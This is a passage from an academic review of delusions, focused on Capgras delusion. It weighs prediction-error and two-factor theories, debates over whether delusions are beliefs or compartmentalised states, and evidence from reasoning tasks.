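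Other research uses an effect called blocking. Once people have learned that apples give a patient an allergic reaction, a reaction to apples and bananas together is no surprise, so they should learn nothing about bananas. *Delusions and prediction error* (Corlett and Fletcher, 2015) reports that among 17 healthy people who did such a task, those with more magical beliefs were more likely to conclude that the second food also caused the allergy (r = 0.5, p = 0.03). Corlett and Fletcher had also found that abnormal prediction-error signals correlate with delusion-like experiences in healthy people (*The neurobiology of schizotypy*, 2012).

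Griffiths, Langdon, Le Pelley and Coltheart reviewed this research in 2014. They found the overall evidence promising but criticised some of the main experiments. In their view, the brain scans showed differences that participants' answers did not, and the researchers had inferred a prediction error merely from activity in a region where they had seen prediction errors before. The reviewers also thought the comparison trials were badly chosen. Corlett and Fletcher reply that scans can be more sensitive than answers, and that the inference is reasonable when the task is so similar to earlier ones. They concede that no single comparison shows that the groups differ in prediction error and nothing else.

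### Why the belief would last

Corlett and colleagues acknowledge that their original theory did not explain why delusions persist. If patients form new beliefs too readily, they should give up the delusion just as readily.

Some researchers suggest that recalling a delusion can strengthen it, even when the person recalls it because someone is arguing against it. *Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions* tested this idea in 2013 with a fear memory. Eighteen people learned to fear a cue that was followed by an unpleasant event. A day later, on ketamine or a placebo, they saw the cue once without the event. After another day, the memory was stronger if they had received ketamine. It strengthened most in people who were most prone to the drug's psychosis-like effects and in those with larger prediction-error signals. An experiment on eight people that used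 rewards partly replicated the result.

The experiment shows how a memory might grow stronger without new evidence. But a learned fear of a signal is much simpler than a belief about who someone is, and nobody tried to argue the participants out of their fear.

Corlett and colleagues also suggest that people gradually stop learning from errors when no belief makes the errors go away. A belief formed early could then survive because later evidence has little effect. This is plausible, but it means that patients first learn too much and later learn too little. *A cognitive account of belief* similarly notes that the theory has a single factor but seems to use different mechanisms to explain how a delusion forms and why it lasts.

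The experimental results are divided in the same way. According to *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder* (2025), some studies find that people who have psychosis or are prone to it change their minds too quickly, while others find that people with schizophrenia hold on to old beliefs for too long. To show that one pattern turns into the other, researchers would have to follow the same patients over time.

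### Recent tests

García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues (2025), in *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?*, scanned 78 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 43 healthy people. Participants chose between two stimuli to win money, and the researchers calculated the prediction error on each trial. The two groups differed very little. Among the patients, those with more severe delusions had weaker activity related to prediction errors in several areas, including the lateral frontal cortex, whereas the theory seems to predict stronger activity.

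There are several ways to defend the theory. All the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, which block receptors for dopamine, a chemical that helps to signal prediction errors. The task involved rewards, whereas Corlett and colleagues had already found that only errors in learning about causes were related to delusions. And if a brain produced errors at random, its activity might be less closely related to the errors the researchers calculated. But if both stronger and weaker activity can support the theory, scans of this kind cannot test it well. Earlier studies are inconclusive. García-León and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found no difference between patients and healthy people, and another that found increases in some areas and decreases in others.

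In *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether different faults in learning go with different beliefs in 452 people, including 181 at high risk of psychosis. In one task, participants tried to find the best of three decks of cards, but the best deck kept changing. More paranoid people were more likely to switch decks even after winning. In a blocking task, people strongly convinced of other odd beliefs learned too much about the food they should have ignored, but learned normally about a comparison food. Paranoid people also learned too much about the food they should have ignored, but learned too little about the comparison food, which suggests a more general problem.

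These results link broad types of belief to different patterns of learning, and Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues acknowledge that the theory had lacked a good explanation of the content of delusions. The distinction between paranoia and other odd beliefs is still much coarser than that between doubting one's wife and doubting one's brother.

A randomised trial, *Prior Expectations of Volatility Following Psychotherapy for Delusions* (2025), studied 62 people with persistent persecutory delusions. After psychotherapy, they expected less change in their surroundings than before. This suggests that therapy can alter the kind of expectation that is important to the theory, but it does not show that the expectation caused the delusions.

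### A rival theory or another level of description

Corlett and colleagues think they disagree with two-factor theorists less than it seems. They say that the two-factor theory describes the structure of the mind, while theirs describes a process throughout it. In their view, the brain has a hierarchy of levels, with perceptions lower down and more abstract beliefs higher up. At every level it compares its predictions with the information coming from below. The first factor could then be a disturbance at a low level and the second a disturbance at a higher one. Corlett and Fletcher add that, if this is right, it may be meaningless to ask whether a delusion comes from an abnormal experience or an abnormal inference.

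The two sides disagree about more than levels of description. Corlett and colleagues claim that enough disruption at either level can produce a delusion, whereas two-factor theorists think a patient needs both impairments. These claims lead to different predictions about patients, however one describes the process. Bortolotti and Miyazono doubt that prediction-error theorists can explain why the ventromedial patients have no delusion without adding a separate factor. McKay mentions one possible answer, that the signal in those patients was too weak to pass some threshold. This is close to Maher's reply that their experiences were probably weaker, and it is just as hard to check.

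McKay also wants to keep the distinction between perception and belief. In some visual illusions, two lines look unequal even when we know they are the same length. If perceptions and beliefs were the same kind of thing, this appearance might count as a delusion, a point he credits to Martin Davies. Prediction-error theorists can reply that an illusion remains at a low level of the hierarchy. But then they need the difference between levels to serve much the same purpose as the distinction between perception and belief.

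Two-factor theorists have adopted parts of the theory. Coltheart and Davies treat a prediction error as what prompts a search for a new belief, which makes it part of the first factor. McKay treats it as the cause of the second factor, comparing it to turning up the gain on a signal that the first factor has produced. Both proposals use prediction error to explain how an impairment works while keeping the claim that there are two impairments. For Capgras delusion, this approach is more promising because it can still explain why the ventromedial patients are not deluded.

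### Whether it can explain a belief as narrow as Capgras

A general fault in prediction errors should affect more than one belief. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, argues that the errors would have to be very noisy to convince someone that an impostor had replaced a relative, and that this much noise should cause a much wider variety of strange experiences. He adds that researchers have found unusually noisy brain signals in autism, which does not reliably lead to delusions.

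Gershman proposes an alternative based on a machine-learning method in which one network imitates real data and another is trained to detect the imitations. He suggests that in a deluded person, the system that generates perceptions produces false content and the system that checks this content classifies it as real. This account is close to the two-factor theory, and it doesn't explain why Capgras delusion is so narrow unless the generating system fails only for familiar people.

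Corlett and colleagues point out that other people's intentions are hard to predict, so false prediction errors may be especially likely to affect beliefs about people. This might explain why so many delusions are about persecution, but not why a man suspects his wife rather than his neighbours, whose intentions he presumably understands less well.

*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* offers a better answer by suggesting that the brain may give the wrong weight only to errors in certain predictions. In Capgras delusion, those would be predictions about how the body responds to familiar faces. This would explain the delusion's theme, but it assumes a local fault much like the one Ellis and Young proposed in 1990. The idea of a general disturbance in prediction errors then does not help explain why the delusion is about a relative.

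The best evidence that a general disturbance can have such a narrow result is a 2010 case report by Corlett and two colleagues, in which ketamine induced Capgras syndrome in a healthy person. The drug acts widely in the brain, yet it produced a recognisable monothematic delusion. But this is a single case, and two-factor theorists could say that the drug weakened both the person's response to a familiar face and the ability to reject a strange idea.

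## Whether a delusion is a belief, and whether it is kept in a separate compartment

All these theories assume that a man with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. Some philosophers doubt that he believes it, because many patients do so little about it. We would expect a man who believed it to look for his wife, call the police and refuse to live with the stranger. *In defense of the one-factor doxastic account* (Frankle, 2021) notes that most patients instead treat the supposed impostor neutrally or politely, or even flirt with her. They also show little concern for the person they say is missing.

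If the doubters are right, these patients do not have a false belief, and we can learn little from their cases about whether a capable mind can keep one. Otherwise, we need to explain how someone can believe such a thing while it changes so little else. A common suggestion is that the mind stores beliefs in separate compartments and consults them at different times.

### What patients do about their delusions

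Philosophers call it "double bookkeeping" when people say one thing and act as if another were true. Bortolotti and Miyazono give two classic examples, the last two in the table below. The first four, from Noordhof's *Delusion and Doxasticism*, are cases of patients who did act on their delusions.

| What the patient claimed | Conduct that fits the claim | Conduct that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A double has replaced his wife | Went out to look for his wife, and urged the double to come with him to the police | Was gentle with the double and seemed pleased to see her |
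| His wife is a former colleague he disliked | Brandished his walking stick when she tried to kiss him | Was willing to leave hospital and let her look after him |
| An impostor has replaced her daughter | Refused food for fear of poison | None reported |
| He has a second head | Shot at it | None reported |
| She is the queen | None reported | Does not behave like royalty |
| The nurses want to poison him | None reported | Eats the food they give him |

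Both sides cite the first patient, Frankle to show how politely patients treat the supposed impostors, and Noordhof to show that patients sometimes search for the missing person. Both descriptions are accurate, so observing a patient briefly could easily give the wrong impression.

The man with the walking stick later told his doctor that his wife would not have been happy about another woman kissing him. This was sensible, given his delusion. He had combined the delusion with something he knew about his wife, and the combination explained his anger.

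Noordhof reports that nearly a fifth of people with delusional misidentification behaved violently as a result. The figure comes from publications from 1988 and 1991, one of them a review of 260 cases. Doctors are probably more likely to publish a case if it ended in an attack, so the true proportion may be lower.

González-Rodríguez, Seeman and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Issues in the Management of Agitation, Aggression, and End-of-Life*, review research on delusional disorder, in which people usually have a single delusion and otherwise function fairly well. At a community mental health service in Barcelona, 15 per cent of 467 patients with the disorder were aggressive. Most of the 467 had delusions of persecution or jealousy, or a mixture of types, so the figure may not apply to Capgras delusion. In another study, 172 of 346 patients had committed offences that led the police to intervene.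 The split is so even that the researchers may have chosen the two groups for comparison, in which case the figure does not show how common offending is.

Violence is also weak evidence that a patient believes the delusion. One study in the review compared possible causes of aggression in people with psychosis and found that aggression was associated with a general disposition to anger. An angry man might attack his wife whatever he believes about her. Similarly, some people with Cotard delusion stop eating, washing and speaking, as we might expect of someone who believed they were dead, but severe depression can have the same effects. The quieter cases are more convincing, because it is hard to see why a man would try to report his wife missing unless he thought she was missing.

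### Imaginings mistaken for beliefs

The philosopher Gregory Currie explains the inaction by proposing that patients only imagine what they claim to believe. *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations* (Currie, 2000) builds on the psychologist Chris Frith's suggestion that people with schizophrenia lose the sense of producing their own thoughts and actions. Someone who does not notice that he is producing an imagining might mistake it for a belief. He would think he believed that his wife was an impostor, when he still believed that she was his wife.

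This would explain a good deal, because we need no evidence to imagine something and can imagine it while knowing it is false. Imagining also has a limited influence on what we do. Children who pretend a lump of playdough is a pie are surprised if someone tries to eat it. A man who merely imagined that the nurses were poisoning him might likewise complain about them but still eat his lunch.

*In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (Bayne and Pacherie, 2005) rejects Currie's account and argues that delusions are beliefs. One of its objections is that a person who mistakes imaginings for beliefs should do so more widely. A Capgras patient who daydreams about winning the lottery, for example, should sometimes conclude that he has won. Currie must therefore also explain why the mistake is confined to one theme.

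A second objection is that the theory does not remove the contradiction it was meant to remove. Suppose a man believes the woman is his wife, and also thinks he believes that she is an impostor. If he is aware of both, he will think his beliefs contradict each other. Frankle points out that this should be about as uncomfortable as having contradictory beliefs. If something prevents the discomfort in his case, it could also prevent it in a man whose beliefs really were contradictory.

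Noordhof, in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, adds that people who think they believe something normally treat it as true. They reason from it and are prepared to act on it, which is most of what believing involves. Currie accepts that such a person is likely to end up with the belief. He could therefore say that the man who wanted to go to the police began by imagining and later came to believe. But then the man did have a false belief, and Currie's theory would describe only how it began.

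Frankle offers another explanation of why patients fail to act. Healthy people often hesitate to do things they believe are safe, such as stepping onto a high glass walkway or drinking from a bottle labelled as poison. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the state that holds them back an "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. A man could be convinced that the woman in his kitchen is an impostor and still be unable to treat her harshly, because she looks and sounds like his wife. This explains politeness well, but it is less convincing for patients who never look for the missing person, since the supposed impostor's familiar appearance would not stop anyone from calling the police.

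### States between belief and imagination

The philosopher Andy Egan proposed in 2009 that a delusion is a state between belief and imagining, which he called a "bimagination". A patient in this state would sincerely assert the delusion and sometimes act on it, but would not fully connect it with his beliefs. Egan's proposal fits the mixed behavior in the table better than Currie's theory does.

Bimagination fits such cases so well because Egan designed it to match them. Noordhof objects that we do not know what else to expect of someone who bimagines something. For instance, we cannot predict from the proposal when a patient will act on the delusion, or whether it will frighten him. Without such predictions, the new term only describes the puzzling behaviour and does not explain it.

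Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar position without introducing a new kind of state. In his view, to believe something is to have a set of dispositions, such as being ready to assert it, rely on it and be surprised if it turns out to be false. His best-known example is Juliet, who sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful but is more drawn to beauty in white people. She has some of the dispositions that go with each opinion, so Schwitzgebel says she is in between the two. A Capgras patient who argues for his delusion but never acts on it would also be in between, with no hidden fact about what he really believes. Tumulty (2011) goes further in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*. She argues that if dispositions determine what counts as a belief, our ordinary expectations of believers must help decide which dispositions matter, and that deluded people then do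 not count as believing their delusions.

Noordhof replies that a state may lack the usual effects of a belief either because it is not a belief or because it is a belief in unusual circumstances. Someone who believes that a gun is unloaded may still refuse to point it at his head and pull the trigger for £5, because he could die if he were wrong. A person whose partner has just died may hear a noise in the next room and think for a moment that it is the partner. We do not conclude that the first person lacks the belief that the gun is unloaded, or that the second lacks the belief that the partner is dead.

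Noordhof calls such circumstances excusing conditions and finds several in delusions. A Capgras patient keeps hearing that he is wrong, and his wife's voice may still sound right to him. He may also avoid thinking about the belief's implications because they are so disturbing. Bortolotti and Miyazono mention another condition. Schizophrenia often reduces motivation, so a person may intend to do something and never do it.

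Theorists could use excusing conditions to classify almost anything as a belief, so they need to check that a proposed excuse is real. If a man is too apathetic to look for his wife, he should also be slow to act on other important beliefs. If he calls a plumber as soon as he notices a leak, apathy does not explain why he never calls the police.

Keith Frankish suggests another alternative to belief, that a delusion may be a policy of treating a claim as true for certain purposes, much as a defence lawyer treats a client as innocent. A patient might follow the policy in conversation but drop it when it threatened his home or family. This explains the selective conduct well, but most people would need a reason to adopt such a policy, and patients gain little from insisting that they are dead or that a spouse has vanished. As Noordhof says, the obvious reason for them to insist on it is that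 they think it is true.

### Ordinary irrational beliefs

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that critics who deny that delusions are beliefs expect too much of beliefs. She and Miyazono set out the critics' reasoning as two arguments. The first is that beliefs respond to evidence and delusions do not. The second is that beliefs guide action and delusions do not.

Bortolotti and Miyazono reply that many ordinary beliefs fail these tests too. People keep prejudices and superstitions despite strong evidence against them, and hypocrites often act against opinions they sincerely express. Delusions sometimes do respond to evidence and guide action. Some critics accept the comparison and conclude that superstitions and religious convictions are not beliefs either. This position is consistent, but it implies that we have far fewer beliefs than we thought. Bortolotti's approach, on the other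 hand, risks asking so little of beliefs that knowing what someone believes no longer helps us much to predict what they will do.

The evidence on how patients respond to argument is mixed, even for a single patient. Bortolotti and Miyazono use LU as an example of resistance, because she kept saying she was dead after admitting that dead people do not usually move or talk as she did. Noordhof uses her as an example of responsiveness, because she slowly gave up the belief. Other patients are less flexible. One woman with erotomania telephoned the man she thought was in love with her. He said he was not in love with her and could barely remember who she was, but she still believed he would propose.

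Carolina Flores suggests that patients can respond rationally to evidence against the delusion, although strange experiences, wishes or biases usually prevent them from doing so. They often avoid such evidence or explain it away, as if they knew what it ought to make them conclude. Noordhof is unconvinced, because a patient who rarely responds rationally to the evidence may not have the capacity to do so, just as someone who hits the bullseye once by luck does not have the capacity to hit it. He still thinks that delusions can be beliefs, because in his view a belief is defined mainly by how it motivates a person across different situations.

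The inferences patients draw are better evidence that delusions are beliefs. A woman with Cotard delusion could feel her heart beating and agreed that people in general would feel this only if they were alive, but she counted herself as an exception. This was a poor way to resolve the conflict, but she would have had no conflict if she had only been imagining that she was dead.

Some people with Capgras and related delusions also watch the supposed impostor closely and ask about past events and acquaintances, and they do so again as they begin to recover. These are sensible ways to find out who someone is, and they correspond to the testing stage in Coltheart and Davies's model of how people adopt beliefs. People would not need to test the idea of an impostor if they were merely imagining it.

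At least some patients believe their delusions. Others with the same diagnosis may not, and one person may move between believing and doubting. The patients who most clearly believe their delusions are those who reason from them and act on them, so their delusions are also the least isolated from the rest of their thinking. Any theory that delusions are kept in a separate compartment has to allow for this.

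### How one person can have inconsistent beliefs

In 1982 the American philosopher David Lewis described a mistake he had made about Princeton. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis had not noticed because he never used them all at once. He relied on his belief about the street in some situations and his belief about the railway in others.

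Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been in separate but overlapping fragments. One contained his belief about the direction of the street, another contained his belief about the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, so each could guide sensible actions. He might have followed the street on foot to go east, and expected to be travelling north when he took the train. When he put the beliefs together, he realised that both the street and the railway ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

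A Capgras patient's beliefs might be divided in a similar way. He might consult one compartment when a doctor asks who the woman is, and another when she hands him a cup of tea. He could then sincerely call her an impostor and still treat her as his wife, even if his motivation were normal.

The comparison fails in an important respect, however, because Lewis corrected his beliefs as soon as he saw that they conflicted, while the man in the 1979 case agreed that his story was unbelievable and went on believing it. Compartments can explain why someone fails to notice a contradiction, but they aren't enough to explain why the contradiction remains after he notices it.

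The philosopher Donald Davidson suggested that a person who deceives himself can believe something and also believe the opposite if a partition in the mind separates the two beliefs. The unwelcome belief is on one side, together with the principle that one should believe whatever the total evidence best supports. On the other side, the person can believe what he wants. This account might apply to some people who deny that they are paralysed, since they have an obvious reason to want to be well. Noordhof doubts that it applies to Capgras or Cotard delusion, because few people want to believe that an impostor has replaced someone they love or that they themselves are dead.

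### Fodor on closed perception and open belief

The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have found a sealed-off belief surprising. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he distinguished the systems that process what we see and hear from the central processes that decide what we believe. He called the perceptual systems encapsulated because they use only a limited range of information, which is why two equal lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after we have measured them.

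Central processes, by contrast, can in principle draw on anything a person knows. A detective may solve a murder by remembering a fact about tides or train timetables. Fodor added that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on how the belief fits with everything else the person believes. This second idea comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. *A cognitive account of belief* summarises his view of beliefs as an interconnected web. Some philosophers prefer an "atomistic" view, in which beliefs are largely independent of one another.

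Fodor used "encapsulated" to describe limits on what information can get into a system. Coltheart and colleagues use the same word for delusions that have few effects. A delusion can be encapsulated in one sense but not the other. LU readily drew conclusions from her belief that she had died, so it had plenty of effects, but for some time she held it despite the evidence against it.

Capgras delusion seems to undermine Fodor's distinction between perceptual modules and central processes. Identifying a woman should involve central processes, which can take account of her ring, her memories and what the neighbours think. Yet the patient's judgement about who she is can resist such evidence as stubbornly as a visual illusion does.

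One way to preserve the distinction is to say that only the missing response to the face comes from an encapsulated system. The patient can't restore that response by thinking, just as we can't make the two lines look equal by thinking. But we don't believe that the lines are unequal, so we still need to explain why the patient believes in the impostor. Defenders of Fodor could accept a second factor to explain that belief.

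Another option is to accept that central belief is less open than Fodor thought, because beliefs sit in separate compartments. Beliefs in different compartments are ordinary beliefs that a person has not yet brought together, and they should affect one another once the person does. Fodor's encapsulated systems, however, are built so that outside knowledge can't influence them, and argument should never change their output. LU eventually gave up her belief, as did MF, who accepted his wife again because of her wedding ring. Their delusions were therefore not encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Delusions that withstand every argument for years look more like the output of Fodor's perceptual systems, or like the beliefs of people who can no longer evaluate beliefs properly.

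### Why no mind can check everything

Even a healthy person cannot check all their beliefs against one another. Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) illustrates this with truth tables. A truth table tests whether a set of statements is consistent by going through every combination of true and false, so each added independent statement doubles the number of lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check a line in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would need more than 20 billion years to test only 138 independent beliefs.

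Truth tables are slow, and computers can test much larger sets with other methods. But many of our beliefs involve words such as "all" and "some", and logicians proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether such statements are consistent. People also have to retrieve a belief from memory before they can compare it with another. Cherniak gives the example of a man who knows that flames ignite petrol but lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty.

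Cherniak concluded that to have beliefs, a person need only draw some of the conclusions that follow from them and take some of the actions they make appropriate. This supports Bortolotti's case that delusions can be beliefs, although Noordhof complains that "some" leaves it unclear where belief ends.

The limit helps explain why a patient might not work out the more distant consequences of his delusion, such as whether he is still legally married or who has been signing his wife's letters. It does not explain why he keeps the delusion itself, because checking the delusion requires only a few beliefs, which his family brings to his attention every day.

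### How compartments could help to correct a delusion

People often assume that a compartment would protect a delusion from criticism. Davies and Egan (2013), in *Delusion: Cognitive Approaches*, give compartments almost the opposite role. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A strange experience produces a belief almost automatically, before the person has thought about it.
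2. Bayes' rule then gives no reason to reject the belief merely because it conflicts with earlier beliefs. The prior probability has already taken those into account, so only new evidence should matter.
3. A person could still assess the belief critically if it began in a compartment of its own. The beliefs in other compartments would be unchanged, and the person could use them to judge whether the new one was plausible.

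Suppose a healthy man briefly has the impression that his wife is a stranger. On this account, he may believe it for a moment. But most of his other beliefs have not yet adjusted to the idea, so he can still use them to see how unlikely it is and reject it.

Davies and Egan consider two explanations of why a delusion persists. One is that the patient lacks the mental resources to assess the new belief against his other beliefs. The other is a failure of compartmentalization, in which the new belief affects his other beliefs before he has assessed it. The beliefs that should have counted against it may then already have changed to fit it, leaving him no independent standard by which to judge it.

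This second explanation suggests that a delusion with many connections should be harder to correct than one with few. The two best-described cases suggest the opposite. LU drew several conclusions from her delusion but gave it up, whereas the man in the 1979 case kept his even though he could see how implausible it was. He seems to have assessed the belief using what he knew about the world, so neither a failed compartment nor a lack of resources for assessing it easily explains his case. Two cases are too few to settle this, but researchers could compare how many conclusions patients draw from their delusions with how long the delusions last.

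### Two files for one person

A narrower division would affect only what someone knows about one person. Hirstein and Ramachandran used the idea of mental files to explain why DS sometimes treated a person he had already met as someone new. The philosopher Sam Wilkinson develops the idea in *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*.

On this account, a file is about whoever we encountered when we opened it, even if most of the information in it is wrong. We recognise someone we know well by opening a temporary file for the person in front of us, retrieving our permanent file on them and merging the two.

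Healthy people also make mistakes with mental files. Someone in a new job might think two women with glasses work in the building, when there is only one, who sometimes wears her hair up. He has a narrow false belief, although nothing is wrong with his reasoning, until he learns the truth at a staff meeting and merges the two files.

In Capgras delusion, the patient fails to retrieve the right permanent file. He sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife, but he has only a new, temporary file for her. In Fregoli delusion, the patient sees a stranger and retrieves a familiar person's file.

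Wilkinson thinks this handles three cases that are awkward for theories on which patients infer an impostor from a missing feeling:

- One patient thought that impostors had replaced almost everyone in a town. People don't expect much warmth from mere acquaintances, so its absence should not seem strange. A widespread failure to retrieve files would explain the delusion directly.
- The woman in the original 1923 report believed that her husband's doubles had themselves been replaced. She should not have expected to feel warmth towards a double, but she might have kept opening new files.
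- People with Fregoli delusion name a particular person. A vague sense of familiarity would not tell them whom they were looking at, whereas retrieving a file would.

The account also suggests why it is useless to tell a patient that the man in front of him looks just like his father. The patient already agrees, but on this view he did not decide who the man was by comparing information in a file, such as his father's appearance. Wilkinson suggests that such judgements may be much harder to override than the appearance of the two lines, in which case the dispute over whether delusions have one factor or two would be misguided.

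This goes too far, because MF changed his mind when he could not explain his wife's ring. If information about a person never influenced the judgement of who they were, the ring should have made no difference. Wilkinson also admits that the account is partly a redescription, since there are no literal files in the brain. To explain the delusion, we still need to know why retrieval fails. Wilkinson mentions that the emotional response to a face might normally trigger retrieval, in which case the explanation would again be the missing response that Ellis and Young proposed.

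The idea of mental files helps to show how small a division could be. The patient may have two files for his wife where he should have one, and reason normally with both, without having a separate set of beliefs about marriage, faces or the police. That fits the man who tried to report his wife missing better than a sealed compartment does. It does not explain why so many other patients show no interest in where their wives have gone, since they still have a file for the missing person.

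### The evidence for separate stores

Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum argued in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) that findings from cognitive science favour many separate stores of beliefs over a single web. People can hold contradictory beliefs for a long time without noticing, and what they remember depends on the cues around them. Both make sense if a situation brings up only some of a person's beliefs and the person checks only those for consistency.

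Mandelbaum has also defended a theory that would explain how contradictory beliefs get into the mind. On this theory, we automatically believe whatever we consider and can reject it only by making a further effort. In one experiment he uses, which Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone published in 1993, people read about crimes on a screen and then sentenced the offenders. True statements were in black and false ones in red. For some participants the false statements made the crime seem worse, and for others less serious. Some people also had to watch a row of digits and respond to every 5.

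| Participants | False statements made the crime seem less serious | False statements made the crime seem worse |
|---|---|---|
| Only reading | 6 years | 7 years |
| Also watching for 5s | 5 years | 11 years |

The distracted participants gave much longer prison sentences when the false statements were damaging, and they later misremembered false statements as true. Noordhof's less dramatic explanation is that people trust what they read unless they notice it is false, and distraction makes them less likely to notice. Either way, the participants accepted false information because they were too distracted to check it. The experiment does not show that they stored it separately.

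The philosopher Federico Bongiorno has applied the theory to delusions, suggesting that a strange experience absorbs so much attention that the patient cannot reject the idea it produces. Noordhof points out that a Capgras patient has the experience only when he sees the relative, so he should be free to reconsider the idea for much of the day and during most interviews with psychiatrists.

Some patients appear to switch between compartments. DS never took his parents for impostors on the telephone, and another man doubted his son's identity only when he could see him. Each man might have had one compartment for seeing and another for hearing. But their bodies may have responded normally to the voices, as measurements showed in the second man. In that case, the men had different evidence when they heard their relatives than when they saw them, and separate compartments aren't needed to explain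 the pattern.

Other evidence counts against a complete separation. The woman who claimed both that her husband was dead and that he was a patient on her ward did so in a single interview. If she had stored these beliefs apart, bringing them together should have led her to revise one, as it did for Lewis. A defender of compartments could say that she switched compartments during the interview. That is possible, but one could explain any contradiction by adding a switch, so the theory needs to predict when switches will occur.

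Researchers could test this by asking a patient indirect questions in writing, so that no face or voice triggers a response. Some questions would be about the household, such as how many people will be home for dinner and whether the patient's wife will be one of them. Others would be about the impostor. If the patient has separate stores, he should treat the woman as his wife when he answers the household questions, and his answers should change when the questions turn to the impostor. If he has a single connected belief and merely fails to act on it, he should leave his wife out of the dinner count too.

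## Why only one belief goes wrong

If the two-factor theory is right, a man with Capgras delusion has a damaged ability to reject false ideas. He presumably uses that ability for all his beliefs, so we would expect him to have false beliefs about his job, his neighbours and the news as well. Yet some patients seem to have only one delusion. John Locke described such people in 1690, writing that a man "of a right Understanding in all other things" might be mad about one.

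In *Understanding Delusions*, Nie (2021) describes two challenges for a theory of delusions. The specificity challenge is to explain why people disregard strong evidence against their delusions but respond normally to evidence about everything else. The evidence challenge is to explain why anyone would keep a belief that so much evidence contradicts. It is hard to meet both. A fault in reasoning would explain why the delusion lasts, but it should also produce many other false beliefs. A single strange experience would explain the narrow theme, but not why patients trust that experience over everything else they know.

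Nie thinks the challenge also applies to schizophrenia, because someone with delusions on five subjects still has ordinary beliefs about thousands of others. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett see no such problem for theories that explain polythematic delusions by a general bias. According to The Psychologist, a 2025 review by Pappa and colleagues found that the themes of delusions are more varied than researchers had assumed. But the review found this variety across patients, and one patient's delusions may still have very few themes.

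### How deluded people do on tests of reasoning

Most of the research uses the task with two jars of beads. *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 55 studies. On average, people with psychosis decided after 1.4 to 1.7 fewer beads than healthy people and people with other mental health problems. The difference from healthy people was about half a standard deviation (g = −0.53). Between 48 and 60 per cent of people with psychosis decided after only one or two beads, but so did 29 per cent of healthy people. Deciding that early is not foolish, because if the jars contain 85 and 15 per cent red beads, two red beads in a row make the mostly red jar 97 per cent likely.

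The jumping-to-conclusions bias is much more weakly linked to delusions than to psychosis. Among people with psychosis, Dudley and colleagues found that those with current delusions needed only 0.6 fewer beads before deciding than those without. People with more severe delusions did not reliably decide sooner (r = −0.10, confidence interval including zero). *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (Doherty, Weber and colleagues, 2025) combined 42 studies with 7,604 participants and found no meaningful relationship between hasty decisions and scores on questionnaires about delusion-like ideas. People with current delusions were still hastier than the general population.

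Even a strong relationship would explain little about Capgras delusion. Nie points out that someone who sees one pink bead and names the mostly pink jar has chosen the answer that the evidence favours, rather than a far-fetched one. He also cites a 2007 review by Fine and colleagues, which found that deluded participants lose more confidence in their first answer than healthy people do when later beads count against it. But they hold on to their delusions despite the evidence against them.

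Tests of the bias against disconfirmatory evidence are more relevant, because Coltheart and Davies think this bias may be related to the second factor. *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (2017) reports that four biases accompany delusions in particular, not just schizophrenia or mental illness in general. They include this bias, jumping to conclusions, and liberal acceptance, which is a tendency to overrate absurd interpretations.

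Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, graded 128 results from 16 meta-analyses. They rated the evidence for the bias against disconfirmatory evidence as poor, or poor to moderate. They found better evidence that people with firmer delusions are less flexible in their beliefs, but warned that one common measure of inflexibility overlaps with the symptoms, since researchers using it ask patients, for example, whether they could be mistaken about the delusion. To show that a fault is general, researchers need to find it on subjects unrelated to the delusion.

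Deluded people also do fairly well at formal logic. *Reasoning and delusions* compares 16 relatively intelligent deluded patients with 16 healthy volunteers on "if… then" statements, syllogisms and judgements of probability. Both groups often made mistakes, though the patients tended to accept more fallacies with "if… then" statements.

Some psychiatrists suspect that people with schizophrenia lack common sense rather than logic. If so, they might do better than other people on problems where the two conflict. For example, the argument "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, but people can be led to reject it because they know its conclusion is false. *Are people with schizophrenia more logical than healthy volunteers?* found that patients outperformed healthy people of similar intelligence on some problems of this kind.

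Other studies have not found this advantage. In *Exploring rationality in schizophrenia*, 38 patients on their first admission and 38 healthy people attempted 29 syllogisms. The healthy group did better on every type, although the difference was significant only for some valid arguments. In *Exploring logical reasoning abilities in schizophrenia patients*, 25 patients also scored lower than 26 healthy people.

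Cardella (2020), in *Rationality in Mental Disorders*, concludes that schizophrenia and delusional disorder can involve deficits in common sense or social understanding, but not in rationality. This may be true if rationality means formal logic. But to reject the idea of an impostor, a Capgras patient needs a sense of what is likely, which is closer to what Cardella calls common sense than to formal logic.

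### People with a single delusion

Most of the people in these studies had schizophrenia or a similar illness, so the results may not apply to monothematic delusions. Delusional disorder is a closer comparison. Alistair Munro, a psychiatrist who specialised in it, described the delusion as encapsulated, meaning that the rest of the personality is well preserved. The delusion is usually mundane, such as a belief that one's wife is unfaithful. The disorder therefore shows that a delusion can be narrow, but it is less useful for explaining why someone would accept a bizarre idea.

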